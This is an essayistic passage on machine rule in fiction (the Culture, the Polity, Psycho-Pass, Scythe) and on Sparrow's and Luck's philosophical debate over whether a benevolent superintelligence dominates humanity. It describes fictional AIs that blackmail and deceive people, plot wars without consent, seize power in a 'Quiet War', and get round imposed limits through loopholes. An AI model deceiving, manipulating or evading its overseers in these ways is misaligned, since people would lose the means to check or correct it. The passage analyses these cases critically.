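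A promise about the launch decision does not cover the software that advises the president. If that software filters the warnings and ranks the options, a president with ten minutes to decide may do little more than approve its conclusion. Two experts in a US–China dialogue proposed wider limits in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the phrase for very different degrees of automation.

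Even a shared definition would be hard to enforce because satellites can count missile silos but cannot inspect software. Pravda.Ru describes proposals that rely on hardware instead. Launch systems would be physically separate from any network that runs AI, intelligence data would reach commanders only through one-way links with human operators, and firing would require two mechanical keys. Forbin's team could have built these safeguards with 1970 technology.

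## The Culture: a free society run by machines, and whether its people have a master

In the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, machines provide the plenty that Colossus offers to people who obey it, but they require almost no obedience. Banks told Strange Horizons that he began imagining the Culture in the 1970s, and he published ten volumes between *Consider Phlebas* (1987) and *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). Banks (1994) explains how the society works in *A Few Notes on the Culture*, an essay that his friend Ken MacLeod posted online for him.

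The Culture began some nine thousand years earlier, when ships and space habitats of seven or eight humanoid species helped each other break away from the states and companies that controlled them. It now has thirty trillion people. Most live on artificial habitats, chiefly Orbitals, which are rings about three million kilometres across with room for up to 50 billion people each. A Mind, an AI far more intelligent than any person, often runs an Orbital from its Hub, and every starship has one too. People live for 350 to 400 years, have no use for money and work only if they want to. Machines too simple to be conscious do the factory work, so the Culture doesn't exploit its machines either.

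AIs helped the early settlers survive in space and went on running things once survival became easy. Nobody votes the Minds into power or surrenders to them. Banks gives them no equivalent of the humanoids' Prime Directive or Asimov's Three Laws. Other AIs design each new one, within broad limits, to want to live, to be curious and to enjoy its own thoughts. Banks thinks it quite possible that such machines would agree to help the civilisation that made them, and that a uniform universe would bore them. Having no fixed directive avoids the trouble the humanoids cause by applying one sentence to everything, but it also means people have no instruction to appeal to if the Minds lose interest in them.

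### Manners, votes and slap-drones

The Culture has manners instead of laws. People stop inviting a rude person to parties, or publish sarcastic stories about him. A murderer is offered treatment and given a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. The philosopher Joseph Heath (2017), in *Why the Culture Wins*, points out that this removes the need for courts and prisons, and so one of the main reasons for having a state.

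Anyone may call a vote on any issue at any time. Each citizen, human or machine, has one vote, and on local matters everyone with a reasonable claim to be affected may take part. A Hub or another supervisory machine usually carries out the decision. The few people who help mostly serve by rota and act as go-betweens, because the Culture tries to give the least power to those who want it most. Votes count for less on a starship, though Banks says even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

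The word "pretend" is hard to reconcile with another part of the essay, where Banks argues that a planned economy can be more productive and more moral than a market, provided that the mass of citizens takes a decisive part in choosing its goals. He blames the failure of real planned economies on the lack of such participation. In his account, the Culture has gone beyond planning, and its people can choose goals whenever they like. But the machines could ignore what the people choose, so those choices are decisive only if the machines act on them.

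The Minds also learn what people want without asking them. Citizens can change sex at will, over about a year, so if the Culture favoured one sex, people would drift towards it and everyone would see the imbalance. They can also release drugs from their own glands by thinking about it, and if most of them spent their lives drugged, that would show something was wrong with ordinary life. Williamson's humanoids destroy this kind of evidence by operating on anyone who complains. The Culture leaves people free to show their discontent, though this only helps if somebody notices.

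### What the Minds do when nobody is voting

Contact is the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, and Special Circumstances is the small section of Contact that does its dirty work. In *The Player of Games* (1988), it needs Jernau Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, who lives in comfort on an Orbital and is bored. A bad-tempered drone called Mawhrin-Skel, which says Special Circumstances threw it out, offers to help him cheat to win a match in a way nobody in the Culture has managed. Gurgeh accepts. The drone has recorded everything and threatens to publish the recording unless he gets Special Circumstances to take it back. In a society that enforces its rules mainly through reputation, this is about the worst threat a famous player could face.

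Contact has meanwhile been asking Gurgeh to visit the distant Empire of Azad, where people win office, including the throne, by playing an immensely complicated game also called Azad. He agrees to go if Mawhrin-Skel, the drone blackmailing him, gets its job back. He beats the emperor, and the empire collapses. Afterwards the small, fussy drone that travelled with him admits that Special Circumstances sent him there to cause the collapse. Banks reveals on the last page that this drone was Mawhrin-Skel in disguise. Gurgeh never finds out and goes home believing he chose the journey to escape blackmail.

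*Excession* (1996) involves a larger deception. The Affront are a spacefaring species who delight in cruelty, and a few Minds think the Culture should have dealt with them long ago. When an inexplicable object appears in space, these Minds use the opportunity to have a Culture ship help the Affront seize a store of old warships, so that the Affront will start a war they are bound to lose. Other Minds discover the plot and expose it. The conspirators provoke the war without holding a referendum, and most of the people on whose behalf they act know nothing about it.

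In the same novel, a ship called the *Grey Area* reads people's thoughts without permission to find those guilty of genocide. Any Mind could do this, but the others refuse to, and they shun the *Grey Area* and call it by an obscene nickname. The privacy of citizens' thoughts therefore depends on the Minds' good manners.

In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture secretly influences the politics of Chel, a world with a harsh caste system, to bring reformers to power. The Culture means well, but the reforms lead to a civil war that kills billions, and it admits its fault. Later, a bereaved Chelgrian soldier named Quilan comes to Masaq' Orbital on a secret mission to destroy its Hub and kill billions of Culture citizens in return. The Hub already knows about the plan and prevents it.

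The Chelgrians had far less protection from the Minds than Gurgeh did, since they had never joined the Culture and so could neither vote in it nor leave it. The Minds thought they were acting kindly and expected their plan to work, as such plans usually had. Its disastrous failure was not due to bias or carelessness.

### The Polity, where AIs rule openly

The British novelist Neal Asher imagined a similar society in which it is clearer that machines rule. In his Polity novels, which began with *Gridlinked* (2001), a hierarchy of AIs under one called Earth Central governs humanity. Most people are rich and healthy, and can live for centuries. The AIs took over in the Quiet War, which *Brass Man* (2005) describes as "a slow usurpation of human political and military power". According to the same passage, the AIs met little resistance because people already despised their human leaders, soon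 saw that the AIs managed things better, and were too comfortable to be easily roused to revolution.

The Polity deals ruthlessly with anyone who resists. Rebels known as Separatists fight AI rule with bombs and assassinations. In *Gridlinked*, Ian Cormac, an agent of Earth Central Security, infiltrates a Separatist cell and kills Angelina Pelter when its members find him out. Her brother Arian, the Separatist leader, then hunts him for revenge. The Polity is also more likely to execute a murderer than the Culture, which leaves him alive and free to socialize under the watch of a slap-drone.

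Most readers would rather live in the Culture than in Asher's harsher Polity. But the Polity's citizens know who governs them, while Gurgeh doesn't. If openness is a test of just rule, as Kant thought, Earth Central passes it more easily than Special Circumstances. Openness doesn't let the Polity's people dismiss their rulers, however, and the Culture is much the same in this respect.

### Why a kind owner is still an owner

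In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told *Life* magazine that once computers got control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Banks used the same word for the humans aboard a Culture starship, describing their status as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow starts from Minsky's remark and asks what would be wrong with being a well-treated pet. Many writers on AI safety want to make sure that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would be friendly. Sparrow thinks this would leave the main problem unsolved. He relies on the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which is unrelated to the American party. Pettit thinks people are free only if nobody could stop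 them at will from doing what they want, while on a common view it is enough that nobody does stop them. On Pettit's view, a slave whose master never gives orders is still not free, because the master could start giving them at any time.

Pettit defines domination as a matter of degree: someone dominates another person to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the person interfering to take account of the other's interests, as the other understands them. A tax that citizens can challenge in court and at the next election interferes with them but need not dominate them.

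Sparrow's argument then goes as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Being free requires that nobody dominates them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them, even if it never does so.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. It would therefore dominate them, and they should not want it to exist.

Sparrow considers several objections to the fourth premise. One is that a friendly AI might interfere only for people's good. He answers that a benevolent dictator does the same and is still a dictator. Another is that the AI might ask people what they want and carry that out. He sees some merit in this, but notes that nobody could make the AI keep asking. He thinks a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can check that power when the government's reasons fail to convince them, and that their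 last resort is to overthrow the government. The literature on superintelligence assumes that people could not overthrow a superintelligent AI.

The hardest case is an AI whose makers guarantee that it will never want to harm anyone. Sparrow distinguishes an AI that will not act against people from one that cannot, and says that only the second would leave them free. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. Anyone who did would also make permanent the machine's first idea of what is good for people, including its errors. The same problem arose with Klaatu's robots, because nobody can change their orders, even to correct a mistake.

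Sparrow argues that a power matters even if nobody uses it, partly because people who depend on a stronger party's goodwill tend to flatter it and worry about its moods. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Culture citizens appear to pass, since they tease their Hubs, argue with drones and generally treat the machines as friends. But the test shows whether people feel dominated, and they can be dominated without feeling it if they don't understand their situation. Gurgeh is rude to his travelling companion and ignores its advice because he takes it for a harmless nuisance. He would probably behave differently if he knew that it had blackmailed him.

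Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should give up their freedom and agree to become an AI's pets. He asks only that they recognise this as a threat rather than a promise. Someone facing famine or nuclear war could accept all of his argument and still choose to be ruled by the Minds.

### Luck's comparison with God

Another Australian philosopher, Morgan Luck (2024), replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that if Sparrow's argument shows that people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist, it also shows that they should not want God to exist. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices. Nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal, and his goodness would not give the people he ruled control over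 him. Anyone who would welcome God therefore has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

Luck gives up the first. He thinks people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them when stopping them is right. He describes two futures. In both, humanity grows rich and decadent with an AI's help and plans to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against them and prevents the attack. The second AI dominates people, but it is plainly the better one to have.

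The comparison with God will not persuade everyone. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hopes there is no God, because he does not want the universe to be like that. Nagel could accept everything Luck says about God and keep all of Sparrow's premises. The comparison also assumes that the AI is good, which is the hardest thing to establish about it. Swinburne's God is good by definition, but people would have to find out whether a machine was good, and a way to remove it would protect them if they had judged wrongly. Luck himself is not confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

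Luck's example of the two futures makes a stronger case, but for narrow domination to prevent an atrocity. It gives much less reason to accept a machine that manages everything, because an AI that could only stop massacres would save the aliens just as well, and people could still run their own hospitals and schools. Klaatu's robots have roughly this limited role.

Luck also mentions parents, who dominate their children even in good families. Unlike the humanoids and the Minds, parents aim to make themselves unnecessary. Luck concedes that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he uses the example only to show that domination can sometimes be right.

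The Culture comes close to Luck's ideal, since its citizens may do almost anything they like and a slap-drone interferes only to prevent violence. But Special Circumstances manipulated Gurgeh, who was not about to hurt anyone, because he was useful to a plan for other people's benefit. Pettit counts such manipulation as interference. Special Circumstances could have told Gurgeh the purpose of the journey and accepted a refusal. The conspirators in *Excession* would say that they too acted for the right reasons, but other Minds disagreed. If a ruler may interfere whenever doing so is right, someone else must judge whether it was right, and in the Culture nobody outside the Minds has the knowledge or power to do that.

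### Whether people can get away from the Minds

The people in Banks's novels are free to leave, unlike those under Colossus or the humanoids. If an employee could earn 95% of her salary elsewhere, her employer can make her job only a little worse before she quits. A citizen who dislikes one Orbital can move to another and lose even less, so no single Hub can impose much on its residents.

Leaving the Culture altogether means giving up much more, because emigrants lose access to its technology. Contact supervises their arrival in the new society to make sure they don't start with too great an advantage, and it reserves the right to step in later. This helps protect the locals, since some emigrants want to set themselves up as gods or emperors, but it also means that emigrants never get beyond the Minds' reach. If all the Minds began to treat people worse, few people would gain by leaving,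 and those who left would still depend on the Minds' restraint.

Banks gives a deeper reason to think that life in space will be free. A government can surround rebels on a planet, but a self-sufficient habitat in space can move away, and destroying it would waste whatever the government hoped to get from it. This is a good argument for the independence of ships. In the Culture, however, the Mind is to its ship what a brain is to a body, so the passengers cannot fly off in it against the Mind's will.

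The best evidence for the right to leave comes from the Culture's war with the Idirans, a religious empire bent on conquest. Ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral and split off as the Peace faction, which still has millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals. Few real states would let a dissenting region secede at the start of a war. But the ships' Minds took part in the decision, and Banks's account includes no case of people leaving with a ship whose Mind wanted to stay and fight.

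Having many Minds also helps. Events in *Excession* turn out less badly than they might because the plotters cannot keep their secret from equally intelligent machines, whereas a single ruling machine like Colossus would have had no equal to expose it. But the Minds who expose the plot act on their own initiative and are no more accountable to people than the plotters are. An aristocracy's subjects may likewise benefit when nobles watch each other, without gaining any control over them. The check would also fail if all the Minds shared the same mistake, which they might, since AIs have designed other AIs for thousands of years.

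If anyone may propose a vote on any issue, the people of an Orbital could presumably even vote to dismiss their Hub. But the Hub, or another machine like it, would have to carry out the dismissal. Most of the Minds in the novels would probably comply, out of courtesy or pride. Pettit would object that the citizens would then hold this right only as a favour from their ruler.

The right to leave and the number of Minds still matter, because they reduce the Minds' domination even though they don't end it. Luck points out that Pettit himself allows freedom from domination to come in degrees. Because people can move easily between Orbitals and there are rival Minds, abuse is less likely and easier to escape. A subject of Azad who moved to the Culture would be far freer, even by republican standards.

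### Would an elected government do any better?

Real democracies don't easily pass this test either. A single citizen can't hope to resist the police, and courts and petitions may do little for a minority that loses every election. Governments can start wars or tap telephones before anyone finds out. The people of a small country next to a nuclear power can't vote in their neighbour's elections. If domination meant that a stronger party could interfere and get away with it for a while, everyone would be dominated.

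The Culture votes more often than any democracy, but elections matter less here than they might seem to. A government depends on the people it governs for taxes, and for soldiers and clerks to carry out its orders. Those soldiers and clerks are citizens too, with relatives among the protesters. If enough of them refuse, the government falls, as several did in Eastern Europe in 1989. The Minds don't depend on people for anything, so a strike by all thirty trillion humans would inconvenience only the humans. Banks says outright that starships don't need their crews.

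An elected government is therefore less open to Sparrow's objection than the Culture is, though this has little to do with its virtue. It could lose that advantage if its army consisted of machines and its revenue came from automated factories. It could then hold elections on schedule and still have a ruling party that nobody could force to leave.

### Heath and Amodei on why the Culture wins

Heath is less interested in who holds power within the Culture than in why the Culture spreads. He calls its government a "benevolent technocracy" of AIs. In his view, older cultures survived because they helped people grow food, fight and keep order. Once machines solve these problems, cultures can compete only on how contagious they are, and the Culture is the most contagious of all. It offers pleasure to everyone. Those who find pleasure empty can find purpose in working for Contact, which brings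 other societies closer to the Culture's way of life.

Heath compares this with *Star Trek*'s Borg, who absorb every species they meet, and says that Banks tricks readers into siding with them. Banks denied this in his essay, writing that Contact tries not to turn other civilisations into miniature copies of the Culture. He added that the Culture does not usually seek immigrants, because that would resemble colonialism, though some individuals and even whole civilisations do join. Heath's best evidence comes from a character in *Use of Weapons* (1990), the retired politician Beychae, who suspects that the Culture believes machines should run every civilisation, as they run the Culture. If Beychae is right, the Minds are not impartial when they settle other people's quarrels, since each success adds another society governed by their own kind.

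Heath goes too far in saying that the Culture has no purpose except to reproduce itself. He could say the same of any society with missionaries. The Culture also lets people leave, unlike the Borg. But he explains well why the war with the Idirans, which killed 851.4 billion, was so hard to end. The Culture's people had no serious occupation except spreading their values, so they could not accept a defeat for those values.

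He also takes Horza seriously. Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Idirans because he thinks the Culture has surrendered to machines and lost all depth. Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) describes the novel as the story of a man who slowly discovers he has chosen the wrong side. Both readings can be right, since Horza may be wrong to prefer religious fanatics but right that the Culture has lost something. Banks himself says that people in the Culture would find a life of mere enjoyment slightly empty, and that they need Contact's good works to feel useful at second hand.

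Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, drew a more hopeful lesson in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In his retelling of *The Player of Games*, a man from the Culture, a society with values much like those Amodei favours, defeats an emperor at a game designed by ruthless competitors. Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are a winning strategy. He says that fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are hard to argue with, and that they build up over many small decisions in a way that destructive impulses often don't.

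The novel does suggest this, because a player's style in Azad reflects their politics, and Gurgeh wins by playing as the Culture would. But the match is weak evidence, because Special Circumstances could pick its champion from thirty trillion people, and someone chosen from that many might beat the emperor whatever their values. Amodei's retelling also leaves out the blackmail Special Circumstances used to get Gurgeh to play. The blackmail disregarded Gurgeh's autonomy, and autonomy is on Amodei's list of winning values.

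### Musk's favourite future

Elon Musk has admired Banks for years. In a 2018 post, he described himself as a "utopian anarchist" of the kind best described by Banks. Tobias Carroll recalls the post with some scorn in *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*. SpaceX has named several of its craft after Culture ships. In July 2026, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, he recommended the Culture books as the best picture of an AI future he had read. The editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, who had begun reading *Excession* because of him, said she did not find that future appealing because the humans in it lack agency. Musk replied that they do have agency. When she called it "minimal" compared with that of the Minds, he conceded that they have it "in their small way".

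This short exchange covers much of the disagreement between Luck and Sparrow. Musk, who once said people might at best become an AI's "pet Labradors", thinks a small share of control is acceptable if life is good. *Excession* suits Minton Beddoes's objection because its main events take place almost entirely among the Minds.

When she said that Banks was a socialist, Musk was "not sure" he entirely agreed. He is wrong. Banks called the books "space socialism", according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk met John Collison for a pint. Here’s what happened* (2026), and in 2012 he told the article's author that the "greedists" of modern capitalism were "evil and wrong". In *The billionaire who did away with money*, the economists Bellofiore and Vertova (2026) complain that Musk takes the Minds and leaves out the society around them, which has no wages and no private owners of the machines. The lack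 of owners also matters for domination, because a company that owned a Mind could use it to dominate everybody else long before anyone had to worry about what the Mind itself wanted.

Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, partly blame Banks. They list Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman among his declared admirers, and argue that the novels justify present-day authoritarian politics by treating Special Circumstances as a permitted exception. The charge fits *The Player of Games*, where the Culture's trick works and a vicious empire falls, but it fits *Look to Windward* badly, because most of that book follows a man whose life was ruined by such an exception.

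The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, attacks both Musk and the novels. It amuses him that Musk recommends books by a left-wing writer, but Banks's politics don't show that the Culture would fail. Ferguson's literary complaint is more relevant to the case for machine rule. He finds something "cartoonish" in the contrast between the beautiful, gender-changing citizens of the Culture and their enemies, whom he calls "Space Nazi adversaries". Almost any government looks attractive beside the sadistic elite of Azad. Banks seldom compares the Minds with a decent, muddled democracy, which would be a fairer test.

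Ferguson also lists the assumptions on which the Culture rests. Two concern space travel and alien life. The other two, which he considers very unlikely, are that AI leads to limitless abundance and that its priorities match those of humans and similar species. Banks supports the assumption about priorities with little more than a hope that intelligent machines would be good company. If that hope fails, there will be no Culture, and the choice between Sparrow and Luck will not arise. Sparrow's objection would remain even if the hope came true, because he already grants that the machine is friendly.

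## Psycho-Pass and Scythe: a machine judge and a machine government with limits

The Culture's Minds could read everyone's thoughts, but all of them except one shunned ship consider it bad manners. In the Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass*, a machine called the Sibyl System scans everyone's mind all day, and the police lock up or kill people based on what it finds.

Fuji TV broadcast the first season of *Psycho-Pass* from October 2012 to March 2013, and sequels followed until 2023. Its main writer, Gen Urobuchi, wanted to recreate the world of Philip K. Dick in animation, according to *Emancipation in postmodernity* (Nakamura, 2017). In Dick's story "The Minority Report" (1956), three clairvoyants foresee crimes, and the police arrest people before they commit them. Urobuchi replaced the clairvoyants with scanners and a database.

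The series begins in 2112. Japan has closed its borders and guards them with drones, and much of the world outside is at war. *No Rest for the Wicked* (Aparisi-França, 2020) traces Sibyl's introduction to the collapse of the Japanese economy. *Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass* (Siddiqui, 2026) points out that the Japanese adopted the system because they wanted stability, not because a foreign power imposed it. Sibyl now polices people and assigns them jobs, and *Mindless happiness* (Cervelli, 2025) notes that it also arranges their love affairs and marriages. SF Encyclopedia's *Psycho-Pass* quotes the official claim that Sibyl has created the "greatest happiness for the greatest number of people".

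### How Sibyl scores a mind

The title Psycho-Pass refers to each person's mental record, which street scanners and drones keep up to date. The record includes the Hue, a colour that clouds as stress rises, and the Crime Coefficient, a number for how likely the person is to commit a crime. Anyone above the normal limit of 100 is a "latent criminal", and the police may confine them in an isolation facility even if they have done nothing.

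Police officers carry a gun called the Dominator, which is connected to Sibyl and reads a target's score when an officer aims it. The trigger locks if the score is below 100, and the gun stuns above 100 and kills from 300. Nakamura stresses that the gun, rather than the officer, determines the level of force. An officer can still spare someone the machine wrongly condemns by not firing, but can't use the gun to stop someone it wrongly clears.

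In the first episode, a man whose score has risen abducts a woman because he thinks Sibyl has already ruined his life. Her terror raises her own score until the Dominator authorises the police to kill her as well. A new officer, Akane Tsunemori, stuns her colleague Shinya Kogami before he can fire, then talks gently to the woman until her score falls. If kind words can lower the score that much, it measures distress at least as much as criminality. The police also affect the scores they measure, much as the officials in Asimov's Multivac story make a crime more likely by trying to prevent it.

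Shogo Makishima causes the opposite problem. He arranges murders and commits some himself, but his score never rises. The series calls such people "criminally asymptomatic". He kills Akane's friend Yuki in front of her, and the Dominator still does not classify him as a criminal. He has given Akane an ordinary gun, but she cannot bring herself to kill him with it.

In one of the 2019 films, Teppei Sugo, a military officer, drops chemical weapons on his own comrades, believing he is delivering supplies. When he learns the truth, his grief and guilt raise his Crime Coefficient, and he becomes a latent criminal. Sibyl thus condemns him partly for his remorse, yet clears Makishima, who has none. In the third season, a secret organisation called Bifrost exploits this weakness by dividing its crimes into small errands. The people who run them, many poor immigrants, don't know what they are helping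 with, so their Hues stay clear.

### A forecast that nobody can check

There is a serious case for acting on forecasts of crime. If the police knew that a man would commit murder tomorrow, it would be wrong to wait until he did. Ordinary law already steps in early by punishing attempts and conspiracies and letting doctors confine some dangerous patients. But a prosecutor has to prove that a conspirator did something, and a patient can usually challenge his confinement. Sibyl's targets have no such protection. In *The symptoms of the just*, Hourigan (2018) describes how Sibyl replaces the courts with a kind of surveillance that compels people to comply.

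Without courts, it is very hard to find out how often the forecasts are wrong. Suppose the police detain 1,000 people with high scores. Perhaps 900 of them would have committed crimes, or perhaps only 50. Either way, none has committed the crime Sibyl predicted, because all 1,000 are in cells, and the police files look the same. A large fall in crime would make the higher figure more likely, but closed borders and full employment might also explain it. To find out, the government would have to release some detainees at random and watch them. If it released 100, it could expect about 90 offenders in the first case and 5 in the second. The test would put some people at risk, and a government whose authority depends on never being wrong has another reason to avoid it.

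Parts of Sibyl already have real counterparts. In *Psycho-Pass Writer, AI Researcher Discuss Fact vs. Fiction of Sibyl System*, Morrissy (2020) describes a December 2019 broadcast, citing the Japanese news site Mantan-Web. The AI researcher Kō Ishiyama said in the broadcast that counter-terrorism agencies were already using data to estimate how likely people were to commit crimes. He saw a dilemma in deciding what makes someone a good person, and whether thoughts a person never acts on should count. Siddiqui adds that real forecasting software often treats arrest records as records of offences. If the police patrol one district more heavily, they make more arrests there, and the software sends them back to it.

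### The people inside the machine

Inspector Nobuchika Ginoza reports Sibyl's failure with Makishima to Joshu Kasei, the head of the Public Safety Bureau. She tells him it matters less that a system works perfectly than that "people continue to trust that it is perfect". If the officers at the bottom doubt the Dominator, she says, the citizens will eventually doubt the whole order of society. Ginoza agrees to submit a different report.

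Kasei turns out to be an android controlled by Sibyl, and Sibyl a network of brains from criminally asymptomatic people like Makishima. The brains claim they can judge humanity objectively because they do not share ordinary human feelings. But someone who feels no sympathy for either side can still want the result that suits him, and the brains want to preserve their system and recruit talented members. They offer Makishima a place among them, although he has murdered for pleasure. They also order the police to take him alive and to execute Kogami, who is trying to kill Makishima. Makishima declines the offer, saying he would rather be a player in the game of life than its umpire.

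Citizens accept Sibyl's verdicts partly because they think no human makes them. Wiener had warned about the owners of governing machines. In *Psycho-Pass*, the people in control are inside the machine, so even someone looking for its owners would not find them.

Its creators did not want viewers simply to condemn this society. In a 2012 Japanese interview that Nakamura translates, Urobuchi says the series is about a world where control saves people and makes them happy. Katsuyuki Motohiro, the chief director, likened the setting to a mixture of Google and Disneyland. But Cervelli quotes a 2014 Japanese source in which Urobuchi describes "a world where peace is kept by not making people think". The government in the series also bans the study of history, so citizens have little to compare their lives with.

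Nakamura concludes that the series confirms the French philosopher Michel Foucault's claim that keeping people secure is itself a way of controlling them. A story can illustrate a theory very well but cannot confirm one, because its writers decide what happens. Urobuchi, for example, could have let people appeal Sibyl's judgments in court.

Akane learns what Sibyl is and keeps it secret because she believes Japan would collapse without the system. She hopes to change it from inside. Cervelli prefers her approach to Makishima's attempt to destroy Sibyl and to Kogami's private revenge, and cites the Japanese critic Fujitsu, who argues that Makishima would only subject people to another form of control. That criticism is fair, but Akane's silence is also a problem, because people who don't know what is wrong with their government cannot help her reform it.

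The second season partly corrects Sibyl. Surgeons have rebuilt Kirito Kamui, the survivor of a plane crash, with parts of many other people's bodies. The scanners cannot detect him because they read one mind at a time. He argues that Sibyl is also a composite and has never judged itself. With Akane's help, he gets a Dominator pointed at Sibyl, which agrees to judge itself as a group and destroys some of its own brains to lower its score. The public has no part in this, and Sibyl's scope widens because it can now judge groups as well as individuals. By the 2023 film *Psycho-Pass: Providence*, it has a "Conflict Coefficient", which Siddiqui describes as a way to judge whole communities.

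The American film *Mercy*, released in January 2026, gives the accused a limited hearing. Chris Pratt plays a detective on trial for his wife's murder under a system he once championed. The judge, an AI played by Rebecca Ferguson, will have him executed unless he proves his innocence within 90 minutes. He can argue with his judge, which Sibyl's targets cannot do. But the court presumes his guilt, and an innocent person who needed more time to find a witness would die. Reviews were mostly unfavourable, and the film took $54.7 million on a budget of $60 million.

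### The one power the Thunderhead lacks

The American novelist Neal Shusterman started from a happier premise: he wanted to imagine a truly perfect world and work out its consequences. In his young-adult trilogy, *Scythe* (2016), *Thunderhead* (2018) and *The Toll* (2019), medicine has conquered disease and ageing, and doctors can revive almost anyone who dies in an accident. An AI called the Thunderhead governs the Earth. It grew out of the cloud, the network where people already stored their data, and it made politicians unnecessary by doing their work better. It looks after everybody, talks to billions of people at once, and lets a few regions try different ways of living, such as Texas, which has hardly any laws.

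Because people no longer die naturally, someone has to limit the population. A human order, the scythes, does this by killing people permanently, which it calls gleaning. The people who set up the order decided that taking a life was an act of conscience, and nobody could prove that the Thunderhead had a conscience, so they kept the two powers apart. The Thunderhead may not interfere with scythes or even speak to them, and scythes obey no laws except their own ten commandments.

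Real constitutions that separate powers usually give each branch of government the means to resist the others, which James Madison argued was necessary in *The Federalist* in 1788. A president can veto a law, for example, and a legislature can remove a president. The Thunderhead has no such means against the scythes. It sees their crimes through cameras almost everywhere, but it cannot suspend a scythe or give evidence against one.

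The scythes have to police themselves. Their second commandment forbids bias, and they review each other's killings at regular meetings called conclaves. But even honest scythes choose people differently. Scythe Faraday picks people who match death statistics from the age when everyone was mortal, while Scythe Curie looks for people who seem to have stopped enjoying life, so one might kill someone the other would spare. If treating like cases alike were all that mattered, a lottery would do better, and nobody would need a conscience to run it. Shusterman's better scythes would answer that somebody ought to feel the weight of each death, and they choose apprentices who don't want the job.

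That safeguard fails once people who do want the job become scythes. Scythe Goddard enjoys killing and gleans whole crowds, including everyone on an airliner. The region's chief scythe has a secret daughter, in violation of the rule against having children, and Goddard avoids punishment by holding her captive. Victims can do little to stop him because another commandment requires scythes to kill the families of those who resist.

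### Keeping the letter of the rule

The Thunderhead obeys the separation but looks for loopholes in it. It may not speak to Citra Terranova because she is an apprentice scythe. When she dies temporarily, it speaks to her before the doctors revive her, reasoning that she is not an apprentice while she is dead. It gives her a name that leads her to her teacher, Faraday, whom she believed dead.

In the second book, the Thunderhead foresees an attempt to murder Citra and Curie but is not allowed to warn them. It gets around this rule through one of its human agents, who lets a student named Greyson Tolliver find out about the plot. Greyson, acting as a private citizen, saves them from a bomb. The authorities then class him as "unsavory", the status of people who misbehave. The Thunderhead, which largely brought him up and is the closest thing he has to a parent, has to stop speaking to him.

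Goddard later sinks the island where the scythes' world council meets, killing the council and thousands of other people. The Thunderhead responds by declaring everyone on Earth except Greyson unsavory and no longer speaking to them, but it still does not take over the scythes. It may choose whom it speaks to, so its silence is within its powers, although most of the people it punishes had nothing to do with the crime.

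Colossus interpreted its instruction to prevent war in a way that gave it more and more control. The Thunderhead interprets its rule just as ingeniously, but to save lives without taking power. The rule alone cannot explain this difference, because the Thunderhead could break it. It runs the world's transport and communications, so it could have trapped Goddard in an aircraft at any time. It obeys the rule because it wants to. A machine with the same legal skill but worse aims would have found more harmful loopholes.

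It is harder to decide whether the Thunderhead should keep to the limit. Thousands of people die who might have lived if it had stepped in once. The reason for the limit also looks mistaken, because the Thunderhead plainly has a conscience. But readers know this only because Shusterman shows them its private thoughts, full of grief and doubt, which the people in the novels can't read. Those people would see a machine seize the power to kill on the grounds that it knew best, with no way to tell whether it would stop there.

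### How the trilogy takes the power away

Shusterman ends *The Toll* by giving the scythes' job to artificial diseases that strike people at random, not to the Thunderhead. The founders of the order had worried that it might fail, so they hid this remedy on a Pacific atoll that they also concealed from the Thunderhead. Faraday finds and activates the remedy, so natural death in effect returns and nobody needs scythes to choose who dies. Meanwhile, the Thunderhead has organised the building of starships on the same atoll to settle people on other planets, as another answer to overpopulation.

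The founders' remedy deals with corruption by abolishing the corrupted office. It works without anyone having to persuade Goddard or trust a machine with his powers. But it can be used only once, and a handful of people decide on it for everybody, including those who fall ill, some of whom would presumably have preferred better scythes.

It also leaves the Thunderhead's own government unchanged. If the Thunderhead allocated houses or medicine badly, people could complain, and it would probably listen, but nobody could overrule it. Most people assume it never makes mistakes, as the citizens of *Psycho-Pass* do of Sibyl. Governments have begun to make similar claims about real software.

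Ordinary citizens would find it hard to tell Sibyl and the Thunderhead apart. Both have brought safety and plenty, and both know far more about their citizens than the citizens know about them. A right to inspect the machine would help greatly with Sibyl, because anyone who opened it would find the human brains inside. It would help less with the Thunderhead, because an inspector would find only hardware and would still have to decide whether the machine had a conscience, as the founders did when they refused it the power to kill.

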